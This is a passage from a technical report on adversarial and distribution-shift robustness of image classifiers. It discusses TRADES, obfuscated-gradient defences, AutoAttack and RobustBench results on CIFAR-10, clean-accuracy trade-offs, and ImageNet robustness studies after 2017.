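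The better-known method of Madry and colleagues (2017) trains a network to give the correct label to the altered copy. In TRADES, the second term doesn't use the correct label at all, only the network's own answer to the original. The designer chooses how much weight this agreement gets by setting 1/λ. Zhang and colleagues varied it on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten categories, with a limit of about 8 in 255:

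| Weight on robustness (1/λ) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As the weight rises, each additional point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. The loss is about 0.25 points when the weight goes from 0.1 to 1, and almost 0.9 points when it goes from 1 to 5.

On a larger network, TRADES with a weight of 1 had 88.6% clean and 49.1% robust accuracy, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for Madry and colleagues' method. Raising the weight to 6 increased robust accuracy to 56.6% but lowered clean accuracy to 84.9%. The same network had a clean accuracy of 95.3% without adversarial training.

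### Defences that only blocked the attack

Outside the contests, researchers mostly tested their own defences, and many of the results were wrong. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, another leading conference. They circumvented seven with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence being tested.

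The seven defences all had obfuscated gradients, meaning that they made the network's gradient useless to an attacker without making the network much harder to fool. Most strong attacks, including I-FGSM, follow that gradient. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying the image. If an attacker changes a value from 103 to 103.01, the rounded value stays at 96 and the output doesn't change. The gradient is therefore zero, and a standard attack has no direction to follow. But a change from 103 to 105 moves the rounded value from 96 to 112, so small changes can still have large effects. An attacker who knows about the rounding can calculate the gradient as if the rounding weren't there and then push many pixels over the threshold.

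The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls gradients like these shattered and describes two other ways defences obfuscate gradients. Some alter the image or the network at random, so the gradient changes direction each time, but an attacker can average it over many tries. Others run the image through a network many times in a row, which makes the gradient shrink to nothing or grow out of control during backpropagation.

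Zhang and colleagues list the accuracy that six defences retained after Athalye and colleagues attacked them. The five tested on CIFAR-10 kept between 0% and 15%. The sixth, tested on handwritten digits, kept 55%, so a circumvented defence was not always worthless. According to Zhang and colleagues, none of the defences in the review exceeded about 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker had full access.

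These defences were published in papers rather than entered in contests, but their authors were also trying to report high robust accuracy. They could raise the reported figure by making the network harder to fool or by making the attack fail for some other reason, and the figure did not show which had happened. The authors need not have intended the second outcome. Kurakin and colleagues observe that adversarial training often produces networks with hidden gradients, although nobody designed it to. As Goodhart's law would suggest, the score was no longer a reliable measure of robustness, and this was noticed only when outsiders tried new attacks.

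### AutoAttack and RobustBench

In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that anyone could run on a new defence without adjusting any settings. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) made it the basis of a permanent leaderboard.

AutoAttack has full access to the network and runs four attacks in turn, each only on the images that the network still labels correctly. The first follows the gradient and adjusts its step size as it goes. The second does the same but uses a measure of error that doesn't change when the network's outputs are scaled up or down. The third looks for the smallest alteration that produces a particular wrong label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so it can succeed against a network whose only defence is hiding them. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it.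 For almost every defence that Croce and colleagues tested, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported.

RobustBench also excludes networks whose gradients are generally zero, networks that behave randomly, and networks that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image. The organisers run AutoAttack themselves. If its output suggests that the result may be unreliable, they flag the entry and test it further. When anyone finds a stronger attack on an entry, the organisers record the lower accuracy.

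These rules are a sensible response to earlier problems, but they also affect what researchers can get credit for. A randomised defence might be robust and still be excluded from the leaderboard. Croce and colleagues accept that this could bias the rankings, and say they will relax the rules if someone finds a reliable standard test for such defences. They also expected that designers might fit their defences to AutoAttack, which is one reason they invite other researchers to submit adaptive attacks. Their caution was justified, since by 2020 Tramèr and colleagues had found that they could break many defences whose designers had tried to test them adaptively.

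### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10

The most popular RobustBench ranking uses CIFAR-10 and allows changes of at most 8/255 to each pixel value. The October 2020 and March 2021 entries in the table below each led it for a time. The 2024 entry still led in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a study of the clean accuracy of RobustBench's models. The 2019 entry comes from *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website that reproduces part of the ranking. The 2023 figure is less certain to be that year's best because it comes from CodeSOTA's *robustbench-cifar10-linf*, an independent tracker that leaves out the 2024 leader.

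| Date of entry | Network | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | 59.53% | 89.69% |
| October 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | 65.87% | 91.10% |
| March 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 66.56% | 92.23% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | not listed |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 75.28% | 93.6% |

(In the name of a WideResNet, a type of residual network, the first number is the depth in layers and the second is how much wider the layers are than in the basic design.)

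This is real progress, measured with a much better test than the one on which TSAIL scored 95.3%. Attackers with full access to the 2024 leader can still fool it on about a fifth of the images it would otherwise classify correctly.

RobustBench can't have caused most of the improvement, because much of it came before the leaderboard. Madry and colleagues' network, from June 2017, had about 47% robust accuracy in Zhang and colleagues' tests, and AutoAttack would probably give it less. The October 2020 entry, a little over three years later, scored nearly 19 points above that 47%. Robust accuracy rose by another 9.4 points over the next four years. The leaderboard may still have helped, since gains could be harder to find at higher levels, but progress didn't visibly speed up once there was an official ranking. By July 2026 the newest model in RobustBench was two years old, so either researchers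 had lost interest in the ranking or its organisers had stopped adding to it.

The gains have several sources, and the ranking mixes them together:

- Extra photographs. Many entries train on images from outside CIFAR-10's training set, which Croce and colleagues say gives a clear advantage in both clean and robust accuracy. The first three entries in the table all did this.
- Synthetic images. In March 2021 the team that led the ranking also submitted a network that had trained on computer-generated images instead of extra photographs. It reached 64.58%, only two points behind the leader, though with 106 layers instead of 70. Better image generators later helped much more. A 2021 entry and a 2023 entry both used generated images and a WideResNet-70-16, and CodeSOTA gives them 66.11% and 70.69%.
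- Model size. Two entries from 2020 both used extra photographs, and the WideResNet-70-16 scored almost six points more than the WideResNet-28-10 (65.87% and 60.04%). They also differed in training method, so size accounts for only part of this.
- Changes to the network's design. The 2023 entry at 71.07% is the same size as the one at 70.69% and has a redesigned architecture, so its gain from the redesign was at most modest.

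The 2024 leader combines a deeper network with MeanSparse, a technique applied after training, and the ranking alone doesn't show how much each contributed. A good part of the overall progress came from using more images and larger networks in adversarial training. That is a legitimate way to make a classifier more robust, but a score that ignores computing power will also favour teams that have more of it. The 2017 and 2018 contests limited how long a model could take, but none of RobustBench's three restrictions concerns speed or size.

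### The cost in clean accuracy

RobustBench displays clean accuracy but ranks models by robust accuracy, whereas the ImageNet competition ranked them by clean accuracy. Teams on RobustBench still can't ignore clean accuracy altogether, because robust accuracy can't exceed it.

Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of 186 RobustBench models from four rankings with that of ordinary models, which are trained without adversarial examples. One of the rankings uses CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 categories. One comparison is with the best ordinary model on the same dataset. Another is with an ordinary model of the same architecture, or of a similar architecture if Bunzel found no published figure for the same one.

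| Ranking | Robust models | Average gap to the best ordinary model | Average gap to a matched model | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, up to 8/255 per pixel value | 98 | −12.0 points | −7.6 | −7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, total change up to 0.5 | 20 | −7.7 | −3.5 | −4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, up to 8/255 per pixel value | 38 | −29.5 | −17.5 | −14.0 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, up to 4/255 per pixel value | 30 | −17.9 | −8.5 | −8.5 (30 models) |

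Comparing a robust model with an ordinary one of the same architecture is fairer than comparing it with the best ordinary model, which usually has a different and stronger architecture. The gap to the best ordinary model reflects both the performance lost to adversarial training and the effect of every other difference between the two. Matching the architecture removes most of that second effect, but not all of it. The ordinary figures come from different training recipes, and about a quarter of the robust models in the largest ranking were trained on extra data, which may make the loss from adversarial training look smaller than it is.

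About half of the matches (94 of 184) are approximate, and all of these are on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. For example, Bunzel had no ordinary accuracy for WideResNet-70-16 and used that of WideResNet-40-8, a smaller network. On CIFAR-10 this hardly matters, as the exact matches give similar gaps. On CIFAR-100 something seems to have gone wrong. Bunzel puts the leading model, with 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its approximate match, which implies that the match has an accuracy of 95.34%. That is exactly the figure given for WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10, a much easier task. WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would put the leader less than six points behind. The 17.5-point average is therefore probably too high, and the 14.0 points from exact matches are a better estimate, though they rest on ten models. (Some of Bunzel's figure captions also contradict the tables.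 One says that no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy, when the average is 87.5%.)

The 7.6-point gap in accuracy means that the average robust model makes about two and a half times as many mistakes on unaltered CIFAR-10 images as the model it is matched with.

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy at any given time, but clean accuracy rose over the years in which researchers competed on robustness. Among the successive CIFAR-10 leaders with listed figures, each was both more accurate and more robust than the one before. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of new robust models rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024, and the gap between them and the best ordinary model shrank from 25 percentage points to less than 14. Some of this improvement came from architectures that other researchers had developed for ordinary accuracy, such as the Swin transformer used in the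 ImageNet leader. Extra data and larger networks also improve both clean and robust accuracy.

### Whether the trade-off is inherent

Researchers disagree about why robust models are less accurate. Tsipras and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that the classification task itself can be the cause. In a simple example from Zhang and colleagues, every input is a number between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between negative and positive in stripes of width ε, which is also the furthest an attacker may move an input. With ε = 0.1, numbers from 0 to 0.1 are negative, those from 0.1 to 0.2 are positive, and so on. A perfect classifier makes no natural errors, but every number is within 0.1 of a stripe with the other label, so an attacker can always cause an error. For example, the attacker can move 0.34, which is positive, to 0.29, which the classifier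 labels negative. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, but no attack can change its answer. Its natural and robust error are therefore both 50%, and no classifier has a lower robust error on this task.

The example proves that the two goals can conflict, but photographs may not be like this. When the attacker moves 0.34 to 0.29, the correct label changes, and the classifier is marked wrong for giving the new correct label. RobustBench's limits on the attacker's changes are meant to be small enough that the correct label stays the same. For example, a photograph of a cat still shows a cat after each pixel value changes by 8.

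Yang and colleagues (2020) instead blamed current training methods. Their argument depends on how far apart the categories are. Suppose that any two images with different labels differ by more than 2ε in at least one pixel value. When ε is 8, two CIFAR-10 images with different labels must differ by more than 16 in at least one of their 3,072 pixel values, as a cat and a truck almost always will. If the categories are this far apart, a classifier could give every point within ε of an image that image's label without giving any point two labels, so it would be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

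Such a classifier exists in principle, but nobody knows how to find it from a limited number of training images. The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to, because a trade-off can be unavoidable for a given method and amount of data even if a better classifier exists. The TRADES results fit this. With everything else fixed, more weight on robustness lowered clean accuracy by almost ten points on CIFAR-10, but by only a quarter of a point on handwritten digits, which are easier to tell apart. TRADES also beat an earlier method on both clean accuracy and robustness, and extra data has improved both. For photographs, this evidence favours Yang and colleagues' view that much of the loss of accuracy comes from methods and data. It does not show that the loss can be eliminated, and on CIFAR-100 the loss is still substantial.

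If the conflict between accuracy and robustness were built into photographs, any contest that succeeded in raising accuracy would eventually have to reduce robustness. If the conflict comes mostly from methods, the decline in robustness that Su and colleagues reported in ImageNet models from AlexNet to NASNet was avoidable.

### Attacks outside the limits

A robustness ranking also has to define which attacks count, and a model may do well against those and badly against others. Kurakin and colleagues warn that adversarial training tends to fit the limit on image changes used in training. A network trained to withstand small changes to every pixel may fail when an attacker makes large changes to the background, even if a person can recognise the altered picture just as easily. Attackers can also rotate an image or shift its colours. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small pixel changes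 necessary but not sufficient.

Effort has concentrated on one kind of limit. On CIFAR-10, RobustBench has 98 models for the limit on the change to each pixel value and 20 for the limit on the total change. Croce and colleagues took both limits from earlier papers, and the first was already the most widely studied, so the leaderboard may have reinforced this preference but didn't create it. Researchers also continued to work on other attacks, and Croce and colleagues cite several papers on them.

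Some unscored properties were worse in robust models. Croce and colleagues found that robust models from their own leaderboard were markedly underconfident, which made their confidence a worse guide to how often they were right. As with clean accuracy, this comparison with ordinary models does not show whether the ranking made researchers care less about confidence.

RobustBench has expanded beyond its original tests and also ranks models on the corrupted photographs in ImageNet-C. Its organisers later added a second set with more realistic corruptions, partly to check whether models had become too specialised to the first, according to project notes reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. The ranking still uses only ImageNet-C, according to the same notes, so doing well on the second set does not improve a team's position.

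## Robustness of ordinary image classifiers after the ImageNet competition

The annual ImageNet contest ended on 26 July 2017 with a workshop that ImageNet's *Beyond ILSVRC* (2017) announced as the last of the series. The task stayed open, and the organisers wrote on the contest's page the same day that Kaggle would host all three challenges from then on (ImageNet, 2017). The classification data had stayed the same since 2012, and the organisers were still maintaining them in October 2019, when the ImageNet site announced an update to the test set.

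Researchers could compete without the contest because the validation photographs had public labels, so anyone could calculate a score and publish it. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) point out in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* that most papers used these photographs to develop and test their models. From 2018, Papers with Code gathered such scores into public leaderboards, one for each task. According to *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026), the site disappeared in mid-2025 and some of its benchmark tables are permanently lost. CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code · Shutdown record* gives the date as 24 or 25 July and names Meta as the owner that closed it, though CodeSOTA runs a rival tracker and took the date from user reports. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, said it would continue the work, but it accepts results only for models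 that are publicly available on its platform.

The end of the contest is a weak test of its effect. In 2017 researchers lost the deadline and the winners' workshop, but an accurate network could still get them a publication and a place on a leaderboard, so the reward for accuracy work (w in the model of divided effort) may have fallen only a little. Suppose that accuracy and robustness work compete (k = 0.5) and that the contest accounted for a quarter of the earlier rise in w from 1 to 1.8. Ending it would lower w to 1.6 and raise robustness work from 0.13 to 0.27, whereas a return to w = 1 would raise it to 0.67. The smaller change would be very hard to detect, especially because Google Brain launched its robustness contest in the same year and research on adversarial examples was already growing fast. The closure of Papers with Code removed a ranking more abruptly, but researchers can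 still report ImageNet accuracy without it.

Researchers kept raising ImageNet accuracy after 2017, so we can check how the robustness of ordinary classifiers, those trained without adversarial examples, changed over the same period.

### Newer networks under attack

The biggest change in design after 2017 was the vision transformer, or ViT, which cuts an image into patches and can combine information from any of them. Later designs mixed features of transformers and convolutional networks. The Swin transformer compares patches mostly within local windows, and ConvNeXt is a convolutional network with several features of the newer transformers.

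In *Robust ART*, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) compared 49 networks from 15 families. They trained every network on ImageNet for 100 passes through the data with the same image processing, so that differences in robustness would come mainly from the architecture. They ran nine kinds of attack at three strengths. Attacks that limit the change to each pixel value used limits of 0.5, 2 and 8 on the scale from 0 to 255.

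The summary measure is the share of photographs on which every attack fails. It seems to count only photographs that the network classifies correctly before any attack, because one adversarially trained network scores 75.8% with a clean accuracy of 74.7%, which would be impossible if every photograph counted. An ordinary vision transformer, ViT-B/16, scored 22.3% at the smallest limit, 0.06% at the middle limit of 2 and zero at the largest. The middle limit is half the one RobustBench uses for ImageNet, yet the attacks succeeded on almost every photograph.

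The choice of attack changes which design looks more robust. ResNets did better than ViTs against FGSM, which takes a single step, but worse against AutoAttack, which is much stronger. Even among iterative attacks, the ranking can depend on the perturbation limit. Under projected gradient descent (PGD), which works much like I-FGSM, the transformer DeiT beat a convolutional ResNeXt at a limit of 0.5 but lost to it at 2.

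A weak test also exaggerates how robust a network is. Tang and colleagues compare a wide ResNet with RepVGG-B3, a convolutional network of almost the same size and clean accuracy. At the smallest perturbation limit, the wide ResNet resisted PGD alone on 36.6% of photographs and RepVGG on 23.7%. When the attacker could choose among all the attacks, the figures fell to 9.6% and 4.1%. The wide ResNet was still more than twice as robust, so networks with nearly the same accuracy can differ considerably in robustness.

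The five networks in the study that were most robust to AutoAttack were all ViTs or close relatives, and none of them was among the five with the highest clean accuracy. This comparison is a little unfair to the transformers, because the shared training recipe suited them badly and kept their accuracy low. Swin transformers did reach the top five for accuracy, but they were less robust to attack than ViTs and behaved more like convolutional networks.

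*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem of a shared training recipe by testing 55 models whose developers chose their own training methods. Its benchmark, ARES-Bench, also replaces the single limit on how much a photograph may be altered with a range of limits. For each of 1,000 photographs, a program searches for the smallest alteration that makes the model misclassify it. The results are plotted as a curve showing the share of photographs the model still classifies correctly as the limit increases.

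Some of the more accurate ordinary networks, including a Swin transformer, started higher on this curve but fell faster under AutoAttack. The ViT resisted large alterations best. After ordinary training on the competition's photographs, the largest ViT classified only 75.2% of unaltered images correctly, slightly fewer than a ResNet-50 with less than a tenth of its parameters. One of the less accurate networks was thus the hardest to fool, as AlexNet was in Su and colleagues' study.

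Higher accuracy did not always make the ViT less robust, however. Developers often pre-train a network on the full ImageNet collection before training it on the part used in the competition. Pre-training raised the largest ViT's accuracy to 85.8%. Liu and colleagues found that it made ViTs harder to fool but Swin transformers easier to fool. Tang and colleagues found that the same kind of pre-training made both ViTs and convolutional networks less robust to the combined attacks used in their study. The studies used different attacks and training recipes, so the effect of pre-training on adversarial robustness remains unsettled.

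Liu and colleagues also tested transfer attacks, the kind used in Google Brain's contest. Transformers generally resisted these better than convolutional networks did. But image alterations made for a convolutional network transfer poorly to a transformer, and vice versa, so a transformer can look robust simply because the attacker targeted a convolutional network.

These studies show no steady improvement in adversarial robustness after 2017. ViTs withstood very small alterations somewhat better than their competitors, but some later, more accurate designs did not keep that advantage. For comparison, Liu and colleagues' best adversarially trained network still classified 62.3% of photographs correctly at a limit of 4. Neither study included attacks on AlexNet, so they cannot show whether the decline Su and colleagues reported continued after NASNet.

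### Changing only the training

Tang and colleagues trained ViT-B/16 with the shared recipe and also with one that other researchers had developed for transformers. Because the network is the same, comparing the two results isolates the side effect that efforts to improve accuracy have on robustness.

| Training recipe | Clean accuracy | Resists all attacks, limit 0.5 | Resists all attacks, limit 2 | Score on corrupted photographs |
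|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as for other networks | 66.7% | 22.3% | 0.06% | 30.0 |
| Developed for transformers | 75.1% | 18.7% | 0.04% | 41.5 |

The second, better recipe raised accuracy by 8.5 points and the score on corrupted photographs by 11.5, but resistance to attack fell slightly. If the attack figures cover only photographs that the network first classified correctly, multiplying them by clean accuracy gives the share of all photographs still classified correctly under attack, which is about 15% with the first recipe and 14% with the second. The extra accuracy therefore came with almost no change in adversarial robustness.

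Tang and colleagues also switched individual training techniques on and off. AugMix, which mixes altered versions of the training photographs, raised the corruption score of an MLP-Mixer (a network that uses neither convolutions nor attention) from 26.6 to 40.3. However, data augmentation of this kind usually reduced resistance to the combined attacks. Dropout raised the ViT's corruption score from 29.9 to 40.5 but usually made transformers slightly easier to attack.

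Some changes improved accuracy and robustness to both corruptions and attacks. Switching a small network called MobileNetV3 to AdamW, a different method for adjusting its parameters, increased its accuracy from 69.2% to 73.6%, its corruption score from 30.2 to 36.5 and its resistance to PGD at the smallest limit from 11.4% to 21.6%. The same switch usually made ResNets less robust to both attacks and corruptions, so s evidently has no single value, even for one technique. In these experiments, s was usually positive for corruption, but for attacks it was sometimes positive and often slightly negative.

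### A second test set for ImageNet

It makes sense to check how well classifiers work on new, ordinary photographs before testing them on fog or drawings. By 2019, researchers had been comparing models on the same ImageNet validation photographs for almost ten years. They might have chosen designs that happened to suit those 50,000 pictures, in which case some of the reported progress would not carry over to new ones.

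Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set of 10,000 photographs in the same 1,000 categories. They took the photographs from the same site, Flickr, with similar upload dates, and paid online workers to confirm the labels under the original instructions. They also built a new test set of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10. They then tested models from a decade of research, including a hand-designed method that preceded AlexNet.

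| Model | Original photographs | New photographs | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors (hand-designed) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 points |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 10.3 |

Accuracy mostly fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. On the contest's more lenient top-5 measure, the best model of 2018 fell from 96% to 90%, a loss equal to about five years of progress.

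Recht and colleagues divide the change in a model's error into three parts. If S is the original test set, S′ the new one, and D and D′ the larger populations of photographs from which they come, then

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

L is the model's error rate. The first bracket measures overfitting to the original test photographs, the second measures any difference in difficulty between the two populations, and the third measures random sampling error in the new set. With 10,000 photographs, sampling error accounts for at most about one percentage point.

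Later models had slightly smaller drops in accuracy than earlier ones. This suggests that overfitting was not the main cause, since the designers of later models had more years of results on the same original photographs to learn from, which should have made the drops larger. The remaining explanation is that the new photographs are harder, even though Recht and colleagues tried to copy the original procedure. When they used only the easiest candidate photographs, the models' accuracy almost returned to its original level.

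The progress on ImageNet carried over to new photographs. From AlexNet to NASNet, accuracy rose by 26.0 points on the original photographs and by 28.2 on the new ones. In Su and colleagues' tests, the alteration needed to fool a network with I-FGSM shrank by about 70% over the same range of designs. The contest scored neither accuracy on new photographs nor resistance to attack, and the first improved while the second declined.

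### Effective robustness

The smaller drop for NASNet might suggest that it was more robust than AlexNet in some way that its accuracy does not explain. To check, researchers need to know how well a model of a given accuracy usually does on the new photographs. Recht and colleagues found that a straight line describes this well:

expected new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

Effective robustness is the difference between a model's actual accuracy under a distribution shift and the accuracy that such a line predicts. Taori and colleagues introduced the term in 2020. For a model f,

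effective robustness(f) = accuracy on the new data − β(accuracy on the original data)

where β is the line fitted to ordinary models.

For example, Liu and colleagues tested a large ConvNeXt, pre-trained on the full ImageNet collection, which scored 86.6% on the original photographs. The line predicts 1.11 × 86.6 − 20.2 = 75.9% on the new ones. The model scored 77.1%, so its effective robustness is +1.2 points. The 152-layer ResNet in the same study scored 78.2% on the original photographs and 66.9% on the new ones, which gives +0.3. The ConvNeXt was 10.2 points better than the ResNet on the new photographs, and the line predicts 9.3 of those points from its higher accuracy on the original ones.

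A difference of about a point is within the sampling error, and the line is only an approximation. It implausibly predicts zero accuracy for any model that scores about 18% on the original photographs. The hand-designed method from before AlexNet scored 35.1% on those photographs, so the line predicts 18.8%, but the actual score was 24.1%. The effective robustness of +5.3 points more likely means that the relationship bends at low accuracy than that the method was unusually robust.

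### Drawings, unusual angles and bad weather

Recht and colleagues wanted the new ImageNet photographs to resemble the old ones, so the shift is mild. Other test sets differ from ImageNet on purpose. ImageNet-R includes drawings, and ObjectNet shows objects in unusual positions and against unusual backgrounds. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption to the validation photographs, such as noise, motion blur, snow and heavy compression, each at five levels of severity.

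The usual measure for ImageNet-C is the mean corruption error, which compares a network f with AlexNet:

mCE = (1/15) · Σ over corruptions c of [Σₛ E(f, c, s) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, c, s)]

E is the error rate on corruption c at severity s. If AlexNet misclassifies 80% of photographs with motion blur and a newer network misclassifies 40%, the value for motion blur that goes into the average is 0.5. Dividing by AlexNet's error keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the result. Tang, Liu and their colleagues report 100 × (1 − mCE), so higher scores are better and AlexNet scores zero.

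Liu and colleagues' results for ordinary networks include these:

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-R accuracy | ObjectNet accuracy | Corruption score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 72.2% | 27.6% | 13.4% | 11.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.2% | 40.5% | 20.0% | 30.7 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.3% | 53.5% | 27.1% | 55.4 |
| ConvNeXt-S, pre-trained | 84.6% | 57.6% | 28.7% | 56.3 |
| ConvNeXt-L, pre-trained | 86.6% | 64.2% | 30.6% | 63.7 |

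The more accurate networks in the table did much better on all three harder tests. Accuracy on drawings and other renditions more than doubled from VGG-19 to the pre-trained ConvNeXt-L. But even the best network failed on more than two thirds of the ObjectNet photographs, so these improvements haven't made the classifiers reliable.

ConvNeXt-S and ConvNeXt-L both have about 84% accuracy, but only ConvNeXt-S, which is a quarter of the size, was pre-trained on extra data. It was 4.1 points better on ImageNet-R and 1.6 points better on ObjectNet, with an almost identical corruption score. Pre-training seems to give some effective robustness to changes of style, but these differences are small compared with those between VGG-19 and either ConvNeXt.

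Accuracy also predicts robustness less closely than it appears to in the table, since a network can do better than its accuracy predicts under one shift and worse under another. With ordinary training, the largest ViT was less accurate than the ResNet-152 but had a better corruption score (35.4 compared with 30.7), while its accuracy on ImageNet-R was seven points lower.

(ImageNet-A, another common test, needs more care. Its creators collected photographs that a ResNet-50 found hard, so an ordinary ResNet-50 scores 0.1% on it. The rise to around 60% for the best networks therefore starts from an artificially low point.)

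### Larger networks and more data

Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) tested many later networks on ImageNet-C and similar collections in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*. In these tests, a lower mean corruption error (mCE) is better. An updated version of the survey covers work up to 2024, so it has no results for vision models released since then.

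| Network | Pre-training | Clean accuracy | mCE | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none | 80.1% | 68.0 | 98.3 |
| MViTv2-B | none | 84.2% | 44.5 | 56.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 400 million web images | 85.1% | 50.7 | 73.3 |
| ViT-L/14 | 400 million web images | 87.6% | 38.7 | 53.1 |
| BEiTv2-L | full ImageNet | 87.4% | 28.6 | 29.7 |

The last column, relative corruption error, helps to separate robustness from accuracy. It shows how much a network's error rises when the photographs are corrupted, as a percentage of the rise for AlexNet. The ResNet-50 made about a third fewer errors on corrupted photographs than AlexNet did, but its error rose by nearly as much, so most of that advantage came from its higher accuracy on clean photographs. BEiTv2-L was much less sensitive to corruption, and its error rose by less than a third as much as AlexNet's.

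The two ViTs in the table come from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million web images and their captions. Despite this varied data, the smaller ViT had a worse mCE than MViTv2-B, an even smaller transformer that was trained only on the competition's photographs and was slightly less accurate. The larger ViT was about as accurate as BEiTv2-L but ten points worse on corruption. Wang and colleagues tested the CLIP networks after fine-tuning (further training) on ImageNet, which may have removed some of the benefit of the broader data. Their results also concern corrupted photographs, and training on web images might help more with drawings or unusual objects.

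Simply making a network larger also had limited benefits. Among networks without pre-training, mCE improved fairly steadily up to about 100 million parameters and very little beyond that. MaxViT-L, for instance, has 212 million parameters to MaxViT-B's 119 million, but its mCE is only slightly lower, at 46.0 rather than 46.5.

Wang and colleagues note that researchers who introduce a new network do not usually test it on corrupted photographs. Corruption robustness improved a great deal even though most designers seem to have paid little attention to it. ImageNet-C has its own rankings, and research on corruption may have influenced some training techniques that designers adopted for accuracy. Still, this is the clearest case so far of an unscored property that improved despite researchers' neglect.

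Wang and colleagues measured the gap between each network's stated confidence and its actual accuracy on the corrupted photographs in ImageNet-C. Of the 24 networks without pre-training, 18 had a larger gap than AlexNet. VOLO-D5, one of the most accurate and corruption-resistant of the 24, had a gap 2.3 times AlexNet's, while EdgeNeXt-S, a small transformer, had a gap two thirds the size of AlexNet's. A user who relies on a classifier's confidence to decide when to check its answer might be worse off with VOLO-D5, even though it makes fewer mistakes.

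### Why accuracy carries over to new photographs but not to attacks

Liu and colleagues cite an explanation by Mania and Sra for why accuracy on the original photographs predicts accuracy under a mild shift. When one network is more accurate than another, there are few photographs that only the less accurate one gets right. Suppose that an old and a new network classify 100 photographs as follows:

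| | New network right | New network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old network right | 55 | 3 |
| Old network wrong | 20 | 22 |

The new network has 75% accuracy and the old one 58%. Of every 100 photographs, the new network alone gets 20 right and the old one alone gets three right, which accounts for the 17-point difference. A different test set might contain more photographs that both get wrong, which would lower both scores. But the old network would overtake the new one only if the kind of photograph that it alone gets right became almost seven times as common relative to the kind that the new one alone gets right, and a mild shift in the test set is unlikely to cause that.

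This reasoning applies reasonably well to fog and blur because every network is tested on the same photographs, which are corrupted without reference to any particular network. A network that has learned to recognise a bus from more of its features can often still recognise it when fog hides some of them, so designers who work on accuracy also improve performance on foggy photographs.

An attacker, by contrast, alters the photographs separately for each network. A new network's higher accuracy on unaltered photographs does not help if each photograph it classifies correctly can be altered, within the allowed limit, to cause an error. Ordinary training rewards a correct answer on the photograph itself but hardly constrains the answers on slightly altered versions.

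This explains how accuracy can rise without improving adversarial robustness, but it doesn't imply that robustness must fall. The mixed results for pre-training and AdamW are consistent with this, since a change in training can happen to make the model's answers to nearby inputs either more or less stable.

### What a high ImageNet rank implies

The results so far concern particular test sets, and someone choosing a classifier will want to know how far they generalise. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, borrow a method for this from psychological testing. They write

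M(F) ∧ A → I

where M(F) stands for the measured scores of a set of models F, A for additional assumptions, and I for the conclusion. The scores support the conclusion only as well as the evidence supports the assumptions.

ImageNet accuracy supports a conclusion about other photographs from the same population only if the test data are independent of the models, sampled in the same way and sufficiently numerous. A conclusion about other datasets also requires performance to hold up across the relevant alternatives. For a conclusion about image classification in general, the categories and photographs must also represent the task, and the metric must capture success at it. Top-5 accuracy is a weak measure of that success. If a classifier labels a miniature schnauzer "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan", its response counts as correct, although four of the five answers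 are absurd.

Absolute scores on ImageNet do not carry over to other datasets. They dropped by 11 points even on a dataset that Recht and colleagues made to match ImageNet as closely as they could. The ranking of models changed much less. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that 16 ImageNet models kept nearly the same order on other image-classification tasks, including CIFAR-10.

They also describe an experiment by Salaudeen and Hardt with ImageNot, a dataset whose photographs differ from ImageNet's. Salaudeen and Hardt took six learning methods that had each raised accuracy on ImageNet and retrained them on ImageNot, where they brought similar gains. This result is stronger than the ones for already trained networks, and it suggests that the designs that succeeded on ImageNet are better ways to learn from images and do not depend on anything special about ImageNet's photographs. Salaudeen and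 Hardt conclude that stable rankings are enough to justify using such a benchmark to track engineering progress, even if no one can take the scores literally.

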